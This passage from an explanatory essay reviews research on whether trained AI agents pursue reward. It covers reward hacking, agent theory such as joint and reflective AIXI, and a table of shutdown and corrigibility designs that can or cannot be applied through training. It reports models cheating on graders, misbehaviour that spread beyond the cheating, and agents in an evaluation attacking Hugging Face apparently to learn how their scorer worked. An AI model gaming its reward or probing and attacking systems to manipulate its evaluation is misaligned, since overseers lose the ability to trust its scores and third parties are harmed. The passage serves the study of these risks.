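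Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its misbehaviour elsewhere by 75% to 90%, even though it still cheated in more than 99% of cases. This supports Turner's view that the reward alone doesn't determine what a network learns, since the model cheated and earned similar rewards whether or not it was told this, but behaved differently afterwards. The result gives less support to the hope that a trained model would therefore ignore its grader, because the model kept cheating.

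Most exploits of this kind require no curiosity about where reward comes from, because a model can stumble on a trick, receive a high score and repeat it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) provides more direct evidence of interest in the grader. It found that when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a July evaluation, their main aim seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked.

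Some models now investigate how people score them, so these results fit Cohen's first premise better than results from 2022 would have. They don't establish his conclusion, which also requires the agent to value long-term control of its reward. A model that cheats to finish one task may not be trying to increase its score on later tasks.

### When the agent is part of its world

The proofs about AIXI have another problem, which would remain even if trained networks pursued reward exactly as the formula describes. *Embedded Agency* explains that AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment, under some assumptions. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that AIXI is itself uncomputable, so if its environment contained another AIXI, its hypotheses would not include the true environment and the usual guarantees would no longer apply.

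Ordinary AIXI predicts only its percepts and treats its actions as free choices made from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter examined an obvious fix, "joint AIXI", which predicts the whole sequence of actions and percepts as if the same laws produced both. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail.

The agent therefore treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose a robot vacuum has two equally weighted hypotheses. Under the first, the hall is dirty and the robot goes there 90% of the time. Under the second, the hall is clean and the robot goes there 10% of the time. If the robot chooses the hall, joint AIXI raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9 before it has seen any dirt. Ordinary AIXI leaves the weight at 0.5 because it doesn't treat its own choice as evidence about the hall.

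Joint AIXI can also fail to learn a very simple environment. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and the environment returns the same digit as the reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole series of correct rewards tends to zero as the sequence grows. Ordinary AIXI's probability for the same series stays above a fixed positive number, because one of its hypotheses is that the environment copies the action, and that hypothesis always predicts correctly.

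Normalising AIXI's predictions is a partial repair. AIXI's mixture includes programs that stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Suppose it gives probability 0.6 to the symbol 1 and 0.1 to the symbol 0, with the remaining 0.3 lost to programs that stop. Normalising divides both probabilities by their sum, 0.7, which gives about 0.86 and 0.14. With this change, joint AIXI eventually predicts any deterministic environment in its class correctly, whatever actions it takes. Whether something similar holds for environments with randomness is still an open question.

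The failure may also never occur in practice. Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions, and an agent that chose its own actions might never produce such a sequence. They don't know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments.

Wyeth and Hutter are more favourable to reflective AIXI, which researchers at MIRI proposed in 2015. It gives the agent and the environments it considers access to the same *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers certain questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The agent is then no more uncomputable than those environments, so it can consider environments that contain agents like itself. A known procedure approximates the agent's behaviour more closely the longer the procedure runs. But the theory gives the agent unlimited computation, so its implications for an agent that improves its own program are unclear.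 Orseau and Ring went further and represented an agent only as bits in the memory of the machine that computes its world. Wyeth and Hutter think this may capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

A trained network is computable, so it doesn't share AIXI's particular difficulty. But it still can't hold a complete and accurate hypothesis about the world, because it is far smaller than the world. Results that require the truth to be among the agent's hypotheses, such as BoMAI's safety theorem, therefore apply to trained networks only approximately.

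### Which designs work as training methods

Designs that need an explicit world model or utility function are hard to apply to an ordinary network. Other designs change only how training assigns or uses rewards, so developers can apply them to a network without knowing what happens inside it.

| Design | What developers need | Can they apply it to an ordinary network through training? |
|---|---|---|
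| Utility based on the modelled world | A world model in which they can identify what they value | No |
| Current-RF optimisation | A planner, and a reward function that can score predicted states | Only if the system includes both |
| Consistency constraint and counterfactual reward learning | Explicit beliefs about the goal and about how feedback arises | No |
| Utility indifference | A utility function and the agent's expectations with and without a shutdown | Not directly |
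| Deference under uncertainty | Explicit beliefs about what a person wants and how they make decisions | Not directly |
| Safe interruptibility | A suitable learning rule and a record of the agent's own choices | Yes |
| Decoupled approval and MONA | An evaluator, and control over which scores train which actions | Yes |
| Random choice between lengths of life | Repeated runs and a count of earlier choices | Yes |
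| Attainable utility preservation | Learned values for additional goals | Yes |
| Staying close to a base policy | A trusted base policy and a measure of divergence from it | Yes |

For the designs marked "no" or "not directly", developers could train a network to imitate an agent of the right kind, but the theorem would then apply only to the imitated agent. The network might have learned something else that looked the same in training, as the agent in CoinRun did.

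The training methods depend less on the network's goals. Decoupled approval, for instance, works under the same conditions whether the network pursues reward, pursues something that usually accompanies reward, or has no goal at all. But it can't guarantee how the network will behave in situations that didn't arise in training.
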